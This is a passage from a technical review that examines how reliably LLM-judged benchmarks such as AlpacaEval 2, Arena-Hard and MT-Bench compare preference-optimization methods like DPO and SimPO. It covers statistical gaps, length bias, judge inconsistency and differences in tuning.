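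For each prompt, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own solution and then chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A strong loss counts for more than a narrow one. The Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies DPO, is used to convert the verdicts into a win rate.

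The researchers estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw many random samples from the verdicts, with replacement, and recompute the score for each sample. The spread of these scores gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

On MT-Bench, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base setting, GPT-4 rated all nine methods between 6.7 and 7.4. DPO and SimPO both scored 7.3, although their raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by more than eight points. Meng and colleagues attributed the similar scores to the small number of questions and to rating answers one at a time, and thought that minor differences on MT-Bench might be random.

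### Agreement with human votes

The developers of both benchmarks checked them against Chatbot Arena's ranking of models. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with that ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, where 1 would be an identical ranking. Their bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for that improvement is weaker than it looks. There is much clearer evidence that length control makes the score harder to raise with wordy answers.

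Li, Chiang and colleagues thought rank correlation was not enough, because a benchmark can get the broad order right and still fail to distinguish neighboring models. They added separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Their agreement score rises when a benchmark ranks a pair with confidence in the same order as human voters, and falls when it reverses that order with confidence. They calculated all three measures for 20 leading models of April 2024.

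| | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, with two turns each |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | None |
| Model pairs separated | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 82.5% | 90.9% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

MT-Bench illustrates their point because its correlation is almost as high as the others', yet it can barely separate models. AlpacaEval's correlation is lower here than in Dubois and colleagues' own test, probably in part because ranking 20 leading models is harder than ranking a wider mix. Arena-Hard also has an advantage in this comparison because its prompts come from the same site as the votes.

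These figures are weaker evidence about preference optimization than they seem. The 20 models' Arena-Hard scores ranged from 8.6 percent, for Vicuna-33B, to at least 60.4 percent, the score of Claude 3 Opus. Most pairs were far apart in score and came from different companies. A comparison of training methods involves two copies of one model, trained on the same data and often separated by only a few points. A benchmark can be unreliable for such comparisons even if it ranks Claude above Vicuna every time.

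The agreement has also weakened with time. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that every alignment benchmark it checked had a lower correlation with Chatbot Arena than its developers had reported, with especially large drops for AlpacaEval and one other. The correlation for the LC win rate was 0.925 or 0.746, depending on whether the ranking also included IFEval, a test with instructions that a program can check. The corresponding figures for Arena-Hard were 0.946 and 0.905.

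### How large a gap has to be

An AlpacaEval 2 score is an average over 805 prompts, and a different set of 805 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. Meng and colleagues list an error for each model under the label "standard deviation", but the values are the right size for standard errors. If the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, a win rate of 40.5 percent over 805 prompts would have a standard error of 1.7 points. They report 1.4, which makes sense because the judge gives probabilities instead.

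The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In Mistral-Base, DPO has a raw win rate of 12.5 percent with a standard error of 1.0, and SimPO has 20.8 percent with a standard error of 1.2. The gap is 8.3 points, with a standard error of √(1.0² + 1.2²), or about 1.6.

| Setting | DPO raw win rate | SimPO raw win rate | Gap | Standard error of gap | Gap in standard errors |
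|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 12.5 ± 1.0 | 20.8 ± 1.2 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 24.9 ± 1.3 | 34.8 ± 1.4 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-Base | 15.5 ± 1.1 | 20.3 ± 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 37.9 ± 1.4 | 40.5 ± 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

A gap is conventionally considered statistically significant when it reaches about two standard errors, which is about three points for win rates between 10 and 20 percent and about four for win rates near 40 percent. Chance in the selection of prompts could easily explain the Llama-3-Instruct gap, but both Mistral gaps are far too large for that.

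This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same prompts. If they tend to do well and badly on the same ones, the true standard error is smaller because part of the error cancels in the subtraction. The Llama-3-Instruct gap would be 1.9 standard errors if the models' scores on each prompt had a correlation of 0.5, and 2.1 if the correlation were 0.6. It is better to subtract the two scores on each prompt and calculate the standard error of those differences. Miller (2024) recommends this method, and *MARO* (2026), an evaluation of a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports, uses it. Anyone with the judge's verdicts on both models can do the same for AlpacaEval 2.

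The listed standard errors apply to the raw win rate but may not apply to the length-controlled (LC) win rate. SimPO's lead over DPO in Llama-3-Instruct is larger on the LC win rate, at 4.4 points, which would be about 2.2 standard errors if the errors were similar. In Mistral-Base, controlling for length instead reduces SimPO's lead from 8.3 to 6.4 points, because its answers were about a quarter longer than DPO's.

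The Arena-Hard results are much the same. The 95 percent intervals for DPO and SimPO do not overlap in three of the four settings. In Llama-3-Instruct, DPO's interval runs from 30.3 to 34.8 and SimPO's from 32.0 to 35.9, so they share more than half of each interval. Requiring no overlap is a slightly too strict test for a difference, but a gap of 1.2 points is clearly too small to distinguish the two methods with intervals this wide.

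Making many comparisons at once also raises the chance of a false positive. Nine methods form 36 pairs, and even if all nine were equally good, we would expect one or two pairs to pass the two-standard-error test by chance. A method's lead over one rival, if picked out of a large table afterward, therefore needs a wider margin than a lead from a comparison planned in advance.

These errors don't include variation between training runs. Each row of such a table normally describes one trained model, and retraining with a different random seed would give a different model. The calculation can therefore show that a particular SimPO model beats a particular DPO model, but not that SimPO generally beats DPO.

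The margins of error also don't account for differences in how researchers run the benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without further training, scored 20.6 percent on Li, Chiang and colleagues' Arena-Hard leaderboard and 22.3 percent in the SimPO paper, a difference within the margin of error. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 55.7 percent on the same leaderboard and 44.5 percent in another table in Li, Chiang and colleagues' paper. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost the same in both tables, at 23.3 and 23.1 percent, so a generally stricter judge probably doesn't explain the gap. The tables may differ in how the Llama model produced its answers.

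### Longer answers and decoding settings

The standard Arena-Hard v0.1 score does not correct for length. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, CPO came first with 22.6 percent, ahead of SimPO's 21.0, and its answers were about 50 percent longer. Meng and colleagues suspected that the lack of a length correction had helped CPO. That is plausible, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so CPO's lead may be due to chance.

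Li, Chiang and colleagues found that answer length affects Arena-Hard scores. When they told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 percent. They then controlled for style by adding four features to the Bradley-Terry model: answer length and the density of headers, bold text and lists. With this control, the detailed version scored 39.8 percent and the ordinary one 41.7 percent. The corrected scores also matched human votes better after they applied the same correction to the votes, with an agreement score of 98.6 percent. The plain Arena-Hard score leaves out this correction, so a lead on it deserves less weight when the models' answers differ greatly in length.

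How a model generates its answers also affects its score. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Meng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral-Base, 0.5 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama-3 settings on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, they always took the most probable token. A method could therefore do better on one benchmark partly because of this difference in settings.

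*SimPO* chose the Llama-3-Base temperature by trying five values with the DPO model, then used it for every method. This choice favored DPO if the best temperature differs between methods, but SimPO still scored higher. Comparing scores across papers is riskier. *RainbowPO* also used a temperature of 0.7 but sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 10 percent of the probability. This usually leaves only one candidate, so its AlpacaEval 2 scores come from nearly deterministic answers.

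### How much depends on the judge

The choice of judge affects how closely Arena-Hard matches human votes. Li, Chiang and colleagues got an agreement score of 90.9 percent with GPT-4 Turbo, 84.8 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66.7 with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6 with Llama-3-70B. Combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini raised the score to 91.5 percent and reduced a slight tendency to rank OpenAI's models too high.

In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o as the Arena-Hard judge. They scored the later version of the Llama-3-Instruct models released by Meng and colleagues, which was trained on ArmoRM's rankings.

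| Method | Score with GPT-4 Turbo (Meng and colleagues) | Score with GPT-4o (Saeidi and colleagues) | Average answer length in tokens (Meng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.2 | 40.9 | 609 |
| IPO | 36.6 | 40.1 | 527 |
| SimPO | 36.5 | 35.1 | 530 |

SimPO went from 1.3 points ahead of DPO to 5.8 behind. If the margins of error were about two points each, as they were for similar models in the SimPO paper, the 5.8-point gap is too large to be noise. A stronger bias toward long answers in GPT-4o would explain DPO's gain but not IPO's, since IPO's answers were as short as SimPO's. The judges seem to score some other feature of the answers differently, unless the two groups used different methods to generate the answers.

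Saeidi and colleagues switched to GPT-4o partly because it was cheaper and partly because its verdicts were closer to those of three volunteer researchers, who checked both judges' verdicts on 100 answers. All 100 answers came from a model trained with the team's own method, however, so the check is weak evidence on whether GPT-4o is better at comparing DPO with SimPO.

On MixEval-Hard, which has 1,000 difficult questions with known answers, the same SimPO model scored 45.0 percent and the same DPO model 41.6 percent, the reverse of their order on Arena-Hard. A language model does the grading, but it only has to decide whether an answer matches the correct one. If each answer is marked simply right or wrong, SimPO's lead is about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence that it is better on these questions. The result does suggest that, for these models, being better at hard questions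 can differ from being rated better by GPT-4o.

Judges are also inconsistent with themselves. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same judgments 50 times per question and attributed 44.7 percent of the variance in scores to noise within a single judge. Rewording the judge's instructions flipped 25 percent of outcomes. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, leaned toward the first answer on 72 percent of questions. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four recent judges on safety, persuasion, misuse and agent tasks and found none reliable on all of them. Changes in formatting, wording or verbosity affected some judges' accuracy.

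Random noise of this kind does limited damage to AlpacaEval 2 because it differs from prompt to prompt and largely averages out over 805 of them. What remains is already part of the standard error. Randomizing or swapping the answer order deals with position bias. A judge's steady preference for a certain style does not average out, and more prompts would only measure it more precisely. In an extreme case, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that uninformative outputs can achieve top scores on all three benchmarks.

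A judge's steady preference is a particular worry when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with materials close to the standard setup. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the copies against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

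Their leakage score measures by what percentage a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 28.7 percent on Arena-Hard and 18.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2. If a copy averaged 50 percent, a score of 28.7 would mean winning about 64 percent under its teacher and 36 percent under the other judge. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, so it depends heavily on the pair of judges.

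Li, Sun and colleagues' main experiment used SFT, which trains the student directly on its teacher's writing. In the Mistral-Base setting, GPT-4 mainly scored answers that mostly came from other models, which passes on its preferences less directly. The effect would also raise every method's score, since all of them train on the same pairs, and would distort the ranking only if one method learned GPT-4's preferences more fully. SimPO might do that, but its raw lead over DPO was just as large in Mistral-Instruct, where PairRM ranked the answers. GPT-4's double role as scorer and judge is therefore probably not the main reason for the lead.

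AlignEval, a newer benchmark, scores models on how well they judge other answers, instead of having a judge compare the answers they write. It comes from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, the 2025 paper that found the weakened correlations. The paper reports that AlignEval and IFEval together match human rankings as well as or better than benchmarks that use a judge. AlignEval may be better suited to comparing different companies' models than to comparing DPO and SimPO, which train a model to write better answers and may not change how well it judges them.

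### What human voters made of a SimPO model

Meng and colleagues had relied entirely on automatic scores during development, so they submitted their best model to Chatbot Arena to see if people agreed. The model was Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-it, trained with SimPO on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. As of September 16, 2024, it ranked 25th overall, compared with 36th for the original Gemma-2-9B-it, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

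People who did not know which model they were reading preferred the SimPO version often enough to move it up 11 places. This is the best available evidence that SimPO does more than please GPT-4. The automatic scores moved in the same direction, with AlpacaEval 2's LC win rate rising from 51.1 to 72.4 percent and Arena-Hard from 40.8 to 59.1.

The benchmarks were less reliable about how good the nine-billion-parameter model was overall. Its LC win rate was 17 points higher than the 55.0 percent of the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but it ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, so it would be surprising if it were really that much better.

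The votes compare the SimPO model with its starting point, so they don't show whether DPO would have done as well. Meng and colleagues had trained a DPO version of the same Gemma model, which scored 67.8 percent on LC win rate and 58.9 on Arena-Hard, but they submitted the SimPO version.

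## The SimPO paper's results and what produced them

Much of the case for replacing DPO comes from a 2024 comparison of nine methods by Meng and colleagues. The table gives the win rates, in percent, for the two Mistral settings. It omits two older methods that scored below DPO on length-controlled (LC) win rate in both settings.

| Method | Mistral-Base, LC | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, LC | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
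|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 8.0 | 27.3 | 16.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO leads DPO by 6.4 and 5.3 points on LC win rate and by 6.2 and 4.7 on Arena-Hard. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain gaps this large, given the standard errors discussed earlier. The paper's more detailed table lists slightly different Arena-Hard scores for two methods in Mistral-Base, 5.8 for CPO and 9.9 for R-DPO, but both still trail DPO.

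The other DPO variants fared much worse. *RainbowPO* points out that each was introduced with a claim to outperform DPO, yet Meng and colleagues concluded that many had no advantage over it. IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO had lower LC win rates than DPO in all four of the SimPO paper's settings, including the two with Llama-3. R-DPO beat DPO in three, by at most 2.3 points. The Arena-Hard results are more mixed, since KTO, ORPO and CPO all beat DPO in the Mistral-Instruct setting.

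Some of these methods may not have performed at their best. KTO was developed with a different optimizer, and ORPO was designed to work without a separate SFT stage. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same SFT model as the other methods, but found that this improved its results. Even so, switching from DPO to one of these variants in early 2024 would have brought little or no gain on this test.

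### The argument for SimPO

Meng and colleagues argue from the mismatch described earlier between DPO's reward and the average log-probability per token, which they think guides generation. Common generation methods such as beam search look for a response with a high average, and researchers use the same average to rank the options in multiple-choice tests. DPO rewards only the change in a response's probability relative to the starting model, so training can satisfy DPO's objective while the model still assigns the worse response a higher probability.

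Suppose both responses in a pair have 100 tokens, and training moves the average log-probability per token from -1.30 to -1.20 for the chosen response and from -0.85 to -0.90 for the rejected one. The chosen response's total log-probability has risen by 10 and the rejected one's has fallen by 5, so at β = 0.1 the weight DPO gives this pair has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18. Yet the rejected response's typical token is still about 35 percent more probable than the chosen response's. With the settings for Mistral-Base, SimPO would give the same pair a weight of 0.90, so the pair would still strongly affect training.

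In almost half of the pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the preferred response still had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. On pairs held out from training, SimPO's reward also agreed with the preference labels more often than DPO's did. The rank correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length was 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO, about the same as after SFT alone. Meng and colleagues attribute the stronger correlation under DPO to its gradient, which sums the contributions of all tokens, so long responses dominate training.

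SimPO had the highest LC win rate in all four settings, which covered two model families and two ways of making pairs, and it beat the next-best method by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Longer answers don't explain the lead in Llama-3-Instruct, where SimPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's. Meng and colleagues add that SimPO's LC win rate is consistently above its raw win rate, which would suggest that it gains little from length. The LC win rate is higher in three settings, but in Mistral-Instruct it is 32.1 percent, below the raw win rate of 34.8 percent.

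The scores consistently favor SimPO, which is good evidence that these SimPO models were better than these DPO models. The evidence is weaker for the paper's explanation, which is that SimPO's reward matches the average per-token log-likelihood that guides generation. Meng and colleagues sampled their AlpacaEval 2 answers at moderate temperatures, which favors likely tokens but doesn't search for the response with the highest average. A few tokens can also change that average a lot.

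In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and SimPO and measured how much each token's log-probability changed. The average fell by 0.30 per token after DPO and by 0.93 after SimPO. About 5 percent of the tokens, mostly word fragments, function words and punctuation, account for roughly two-thirds of DPO's drop and half of SimPO's. Im and colleagues think this is why a model can write better answers even as the chosen responses in its training data become less probable. If so, a response's average log-probability only loosely predicts what the model will write, and DPO's mismatched pairs may do less harm than one would expect from how many there are.

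### Taking the two losses apart

Meng and colleagues removed length normalization and the target margin from SimPO one at a time. They also added each part to DPO after other researchers asked whether these parts would help DPO too.

| Loss | Mistral-Base, LC | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, LC | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
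| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 14.7 |

Without length normalization, SimPO's LC win rate falls below DPO's in both settings, as expected for a method with no reference model to offset the effect of length. When the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, its summed log-probability is usually higher before training begins, so the loss is low and the model learns little from the pair. When the chosen response is longer, training causes the inflation described earlier. The correlation between average log-probability and length rose to 0.82, and Meng and colleagues saw the model produce long, repetitive text. In Mistral-Instruct, however, the model trained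 without length normalization gave slightly shorter AlpacaEval 2 answers than ordinary SimPO and still scored 13 points lower, so wordiness can't fully explain the drop.

Part of the drop may come from β. A value of 2 or 2.5 is far too large for a loss without length normalization, as the earlier example of DPO with β = 2 showed. Meng and colleagues list the β values for their main runs but not for these ablations. If they kept β unchanged, the ablation measures the effect of a badly scaled loss as well as the effect of removing normalization.

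Removing the margin lowered the LC win rate by 4.7 points in Mistral-Base but only 1.2 in Mistral-Instruct, because the margin was much smaller in Mistral-Instruct. To reach the target, the chosen response had to lead the rejected one by 0.8 in average log-probability in Mistral-Base, but by only 0.12 in Mistral-Instruct, where β was 2.5 and γ was 0.3.

Meng and colleagues also tried a range of values for the margin γ. As γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. A model that ranks pairs more accurately evidently doesn't always write better answers, which makes SimPO's higher ranking accuracy weaker evidence for the method.

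The most revealing of these experiments adds length normalization to DPO, which raises its LC win rate in Mistral-Base from 15.1 to 21.0 percent, half a point below SimPO. This closes more than 90 percent of the gap between DPO and SimPO on LC win rate and about three-quarters of the gap on Arena-Hard. On raw win rate, SimPO stays 3.1 points ahead, a little under two standard errors. Since length-normalized DPO still uses a reference model, most of SimPO's lead over DPO in this setting does not depend on a reward that matches the likelihood used in generation.

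The algebra makes this less surprising. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model. The quantities inside σ are then:

$$\text{SimPO:}\quad \beta\,\Delta_\theta - \gamma \qquad\qquad \text{Length-normalized DPO:}\quad \beta\,\Delta_\theta - \beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

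Both losses push the chosen response's average log-probability per token above the rejected one's. SimPO uses the same target margin for every pair, while length-normalized DPO uses a larger one for pairs where the reference model already favored the chosen response. This also suggests why adding a constant margin did not improve ordinary DPO in Mistral-Base, since, as Meng and colleagues point out, the reference model already supplies a margin for each pair.

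In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the same length-normalized loss at about the same time and called it LN-DPO. They suggest that its varying margin makes it less sensitive to wrong labels, because it trains less strongly on pairs where the reference model scored the two responses similarly or favored the rejected one.

One study compared DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, using data about safety and helpfulness. At their best settings, the three methods differed by at most about 0.05 points in average reward-model score. The best SimPO model beat the best DPO model on 51.1 percent of prompts and lost on 47.5 percent. But DPO got much worse away from its best settings, while the two length-normalized methods, LN-DPO and SimPO, held up better. The model and task differed from those in the standard test,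 so these results are weak evidence about the size of the gap in that test. They do raise the possibility that length normalization helps partly by making good settings easier to find.

Length normalization predates SimPO. *AlphaPO* (2025) traces it to ORPO, and credits SimPO with establishing how much it matters and with inspiring a similar change in Tülu, a project led by Lambert. Judging by the ablations, length normalization is a better candidate for general use than the full SimPO method, at least for data like UltraFeedback's existing pairs.

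### Why length normalization helps in one setting and not the other

In Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowers DPO's LC win rate from 26.8 to 21.7 percent. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The chosen response tends to be longer than the rejected one in UltraFeedback's existing pairs, while the two are similar in length in Mistral-Instruct, where the model wrote both.

For example, suppose a chosen response has 400 tokens and a rejected one has 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The chosen response's total log-probability rises by 20 and the rejected one's by 10. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. Length-normalized DPO compares the average gain per token, which is 0.05 for both responses, so its loss stays the same. In most UltraFeedback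 pairs the chosen response is longer, so DPO's false reductions in loss tend to add up across the dataset instead of canceling out.

The damage can occur without longer answers. In Mistral-Base, the DPO model's answers were shorter than SimPO's. The example suggests that length can use up some of the training signal that should have taught the model about quality.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Xiao and colleagues, tested a different idea, but its experiments provide a useful check. They argue that SimPO leaves a mismatch of its own, because it weights every token equally even though the first few tokens steer the rest of the answer. When they had models complete UltraFeedback responses from various points, most of the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses appeared early. Their remedy, POET, is the equal-length cut mentioned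 earlier, and they compared it with several alternatives in Mistral-Base.

| Change to training | DPO, LC | SimPO, LC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| Cut both responses to the shorter one's length (POET) | 24.7 | 24.2 |
| Cut each response to half its own length | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Compute the reward on a random subset of tokens (SamPO) | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| Give later tokens less and less weight (D²PO) | 15.1 | 12.5 |

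SimPO's lead over DPO disappears when the chosen and rejected responses are the same length. This comparison uses the SimPO paper's hyperparameters, so new tuning for DPO can't be the reason. POET raises DPO's score by 11.8 points. SamPO, which aims to remove length bias without regard to token position, raises it by 9.5, while D²PO, which emphasizes early tokens, raises it by only 2.2. Most of DPO's improvement from POET therefore seems to come from removing the length difference. SamPO doesn't improve SimPO, as expected, since SimPO already divides by length. SimPO's 4.2-point gain from POET is harder to explain this way and may reflect the importance of early tokens.

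Xiao and colleagues saw a similar contrast between kinds of data. Their cut raised DPO's LC win rate by more than 11 points in both Base settings, but by only 4.5 points on Llama-3-Instruct and 1.3 on Gemma-2, where the models had generated their own pairs. This fits Meng and colleagues' explanation, but not perfectly, because in Llama-3-Base the LC win rate of SimPO without the cut was still 11 points higher than that of ordinary DPO, well above the 3.8-point difference Meng and colleagues had found there.

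The explanation does not cover the five-point drop in Mistral-Instruct. If both responses in a pair have the same length $n$, length-normalized DPO is DPO with β divided by $n$. With similar lengths and a well-chosen β, the two methods should score about the same. An unsuitable β, an unsuitable learning rate, or chance differences between training runs could have caused the drop.

Im and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with length-normalized DPO, but directly on UltraFeedback. It reached an LC win rate of 20.2 percent, compared with 23.7 for ordinary DPO. This would count against the explanation from the data, because normalization should have helped on these pairs, but the two figures come from different tables. A third method that appears in both tables scored 22.1 percent in one and 25.5 in the other, a gap about as large as the one between the two versions of DPO.

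Their main table compares DPO and SimPO more reliably. SimPO leads by 2.7 points on LC win rate and by 1.6 on raw win rate, though the raw win rate gap is within the margin of error. With OLMo-7B-SFT, a fully open model, DPO leads instead, with an LC win rate of 9.0 percent to SimPO's 5.2. Im and colleagues found SimPO difficult to apply to OLMo.

### Better pairs and stronger models

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs for Llama-3-Instruct with the stronger ArmoRM reward model and called the result version 0.2. In September they added Gemma-2-9B. The table shows SimPO's lead over DPO in percentage points.

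| Setting | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 5.3 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 3.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.6 | not given | 0.2 |

On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead almost disappears with the stronger chat models. On raw win rate, both methods reach 47.5 percent in version 0.2. Meng and colleagues say that a strong starting model and better data make the differences between algorithms smaller.

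The LC win rate shows no such trend. In version 0.2 it is 53.7 percent for SimPO and 48.2 percent for DPO. The raw win rates are equal, so SimPO's lead comes from the correction for length, and DPO's answers were about 13 percent longer. If some of that extra text was useful, the lead is weaker evidence for SimPO, because the correction discounts useful text too.

Replacing the reward model that ranked the data improved results more than replacing the loss. With the new ranking, DPO's LC win rate rose 7.9 points, from 40.3 to 48.2 percent, which was higher than SimPO's 44.7 percent with the old ranking. SimPO gained 9.0 points with the new ranking, but Meng and colleagues also changed its β from 2.5 to 10 and its margin from 1.4 to 3.

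For Gemma-2, the SimPO paper reports results for one DPO model and three SimPO models trained at different learning rates. The SimPO models had LC win rates of 71.0 to 72.4 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for DPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 58.9, two of the SimPO models scored 58.3, and the third, which was the one released, scored 59.1. The Arena-Hard result is more fairly described as a tie than as a win for SimPO.

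### RainbowPO's test of seven components

*RainbowPO*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, extends this kind of ablation to more methods. It breaks about ten preference losses into seven components and tests them in one setup. Besides length normalization, the margin and the SFT term, these are:

- the link function, which turns the difference in rewards into a loss, such as DPO's logistic loss or IPO's squared error
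- the reference policy, which can be the SFT model, nothing at all, or a mixture
- contextual scaling, which weights each pair by how predictable its responses are to the reference model
- rejection sampling, which generates many responses and favors the highly ranked ones when making pairs.

The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and built their pairs the same way as version 0.2. Most models trained for three epochs. Both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B judged the answers to AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the average change in points across both judges and both kinds of win rate.

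| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | already included |
| Mixed reference policy | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | -0.93 |
| Margin | -0.74 | -0.51 |
| Squared-error loss | -1.21 | not tested |
| SFT term | not tested | -2.26 |

Length normalization is the only component that clearly helped when added to DPO by itself, and its effect was small. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it raised the LC win rate from 41.9 to 44.3 percent and left the raw win rate at about 42.3. Answers became about 10 percent shorter, so on these self-generated pairs it mainly produced similarly appealing answers in fewer words. Most of the other changes are too small to distinguish from noise.

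The SFT term did the most harm. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO in version 0.2, the LC win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4 percent, though the model kept more of its mathematical ability. CPO and ORPO both include an SFT term, which may be one reason they trail DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

As in the SimPO paper's Mistral-Base experiment, a margin did not help DPO. *RainbowPO* concludes that SimPO's γ is better understood as a stand-in for a reference model. It corresponds to an imaginary reference that favors the chosen response by the same amount on every pair. This suggests blending it with the real one:

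$$\beta\,\Delta_\theta - \big[\alpha\,\beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\big]$$

Setting α to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives length-normalized DPO. The best value in the experiments was 0.25, so some information from the reference model seems useful even though SimPO does well without it. Mixing the two methods raised length-normalized DPO's LC win rate from 44.3 to 47.5 percent.

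The final method, also called RainbowPO, combines length normalization, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. Together with a change to the learning-rate warm-up, these components brought the LC win rate to 51.7 percent. Removing length normalization lowered the win rate by 6.0 points, while removing contextual scaling lowered it by 3.1 and removing the mixed reference by 1.1. These drops don't match the gains from adding each component separately, so the components interact, and none makes a fixed contribution that would carry over to another method.

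The same experiments show how much the training schedule can affect a comparison. After one epoch, SimPO's LC win rate was 48.0 percent and DPO's was 38.0. After three epochs and some further adjustment, SimPO was at 48.4 percent and DPO had risen to 43.7. The gap in raw win rate shrank from 3.8 points to 0.6, and with Llama-3-70B as judge, DPO had the higher raw win rate. The SimPO paper trains every method for one epoch, which suits SimPO much better than DPO for this model and dataset.

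RainbowPO's main result may also depend on the learning rate. RainbowPO describes a search that added length normalization, tuned only β and kept the learning rate fixed, but its hyperparameter list gives a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary DPO and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the length-normalized version. In version 0.2 of the SimPO experiments, doubling the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ raised SimPO's LC win rate from 44.6 to 53.7 percent. The 2.4-point gain in RainbowPO after adding length normalization could therefore come partly or entirely from the higher rate, and only a run of ordinary DPO at that rate could separate the two effects.

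## How much tuning DPO and its rivals received

A benchmark score depends on the training settings as well as the loss, as the learning rates in *RainbowPO* illustrate. A method can score higher because its developers searched longer for good settings or happened to try the right values. Meng and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had neglected their baselines, and promised "thorough hyperparameter tuning for all methods compared in our experiments". Their appendix lists the values they searched, so readers can check how evenly they tuned the methods.

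### The search ranges in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for every method: 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. They also searched the hyperparameters specific to each loss. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed to try every combination. SLiC-HF, an older ranking loss, scored below DPO on LC win rate in all four settings.
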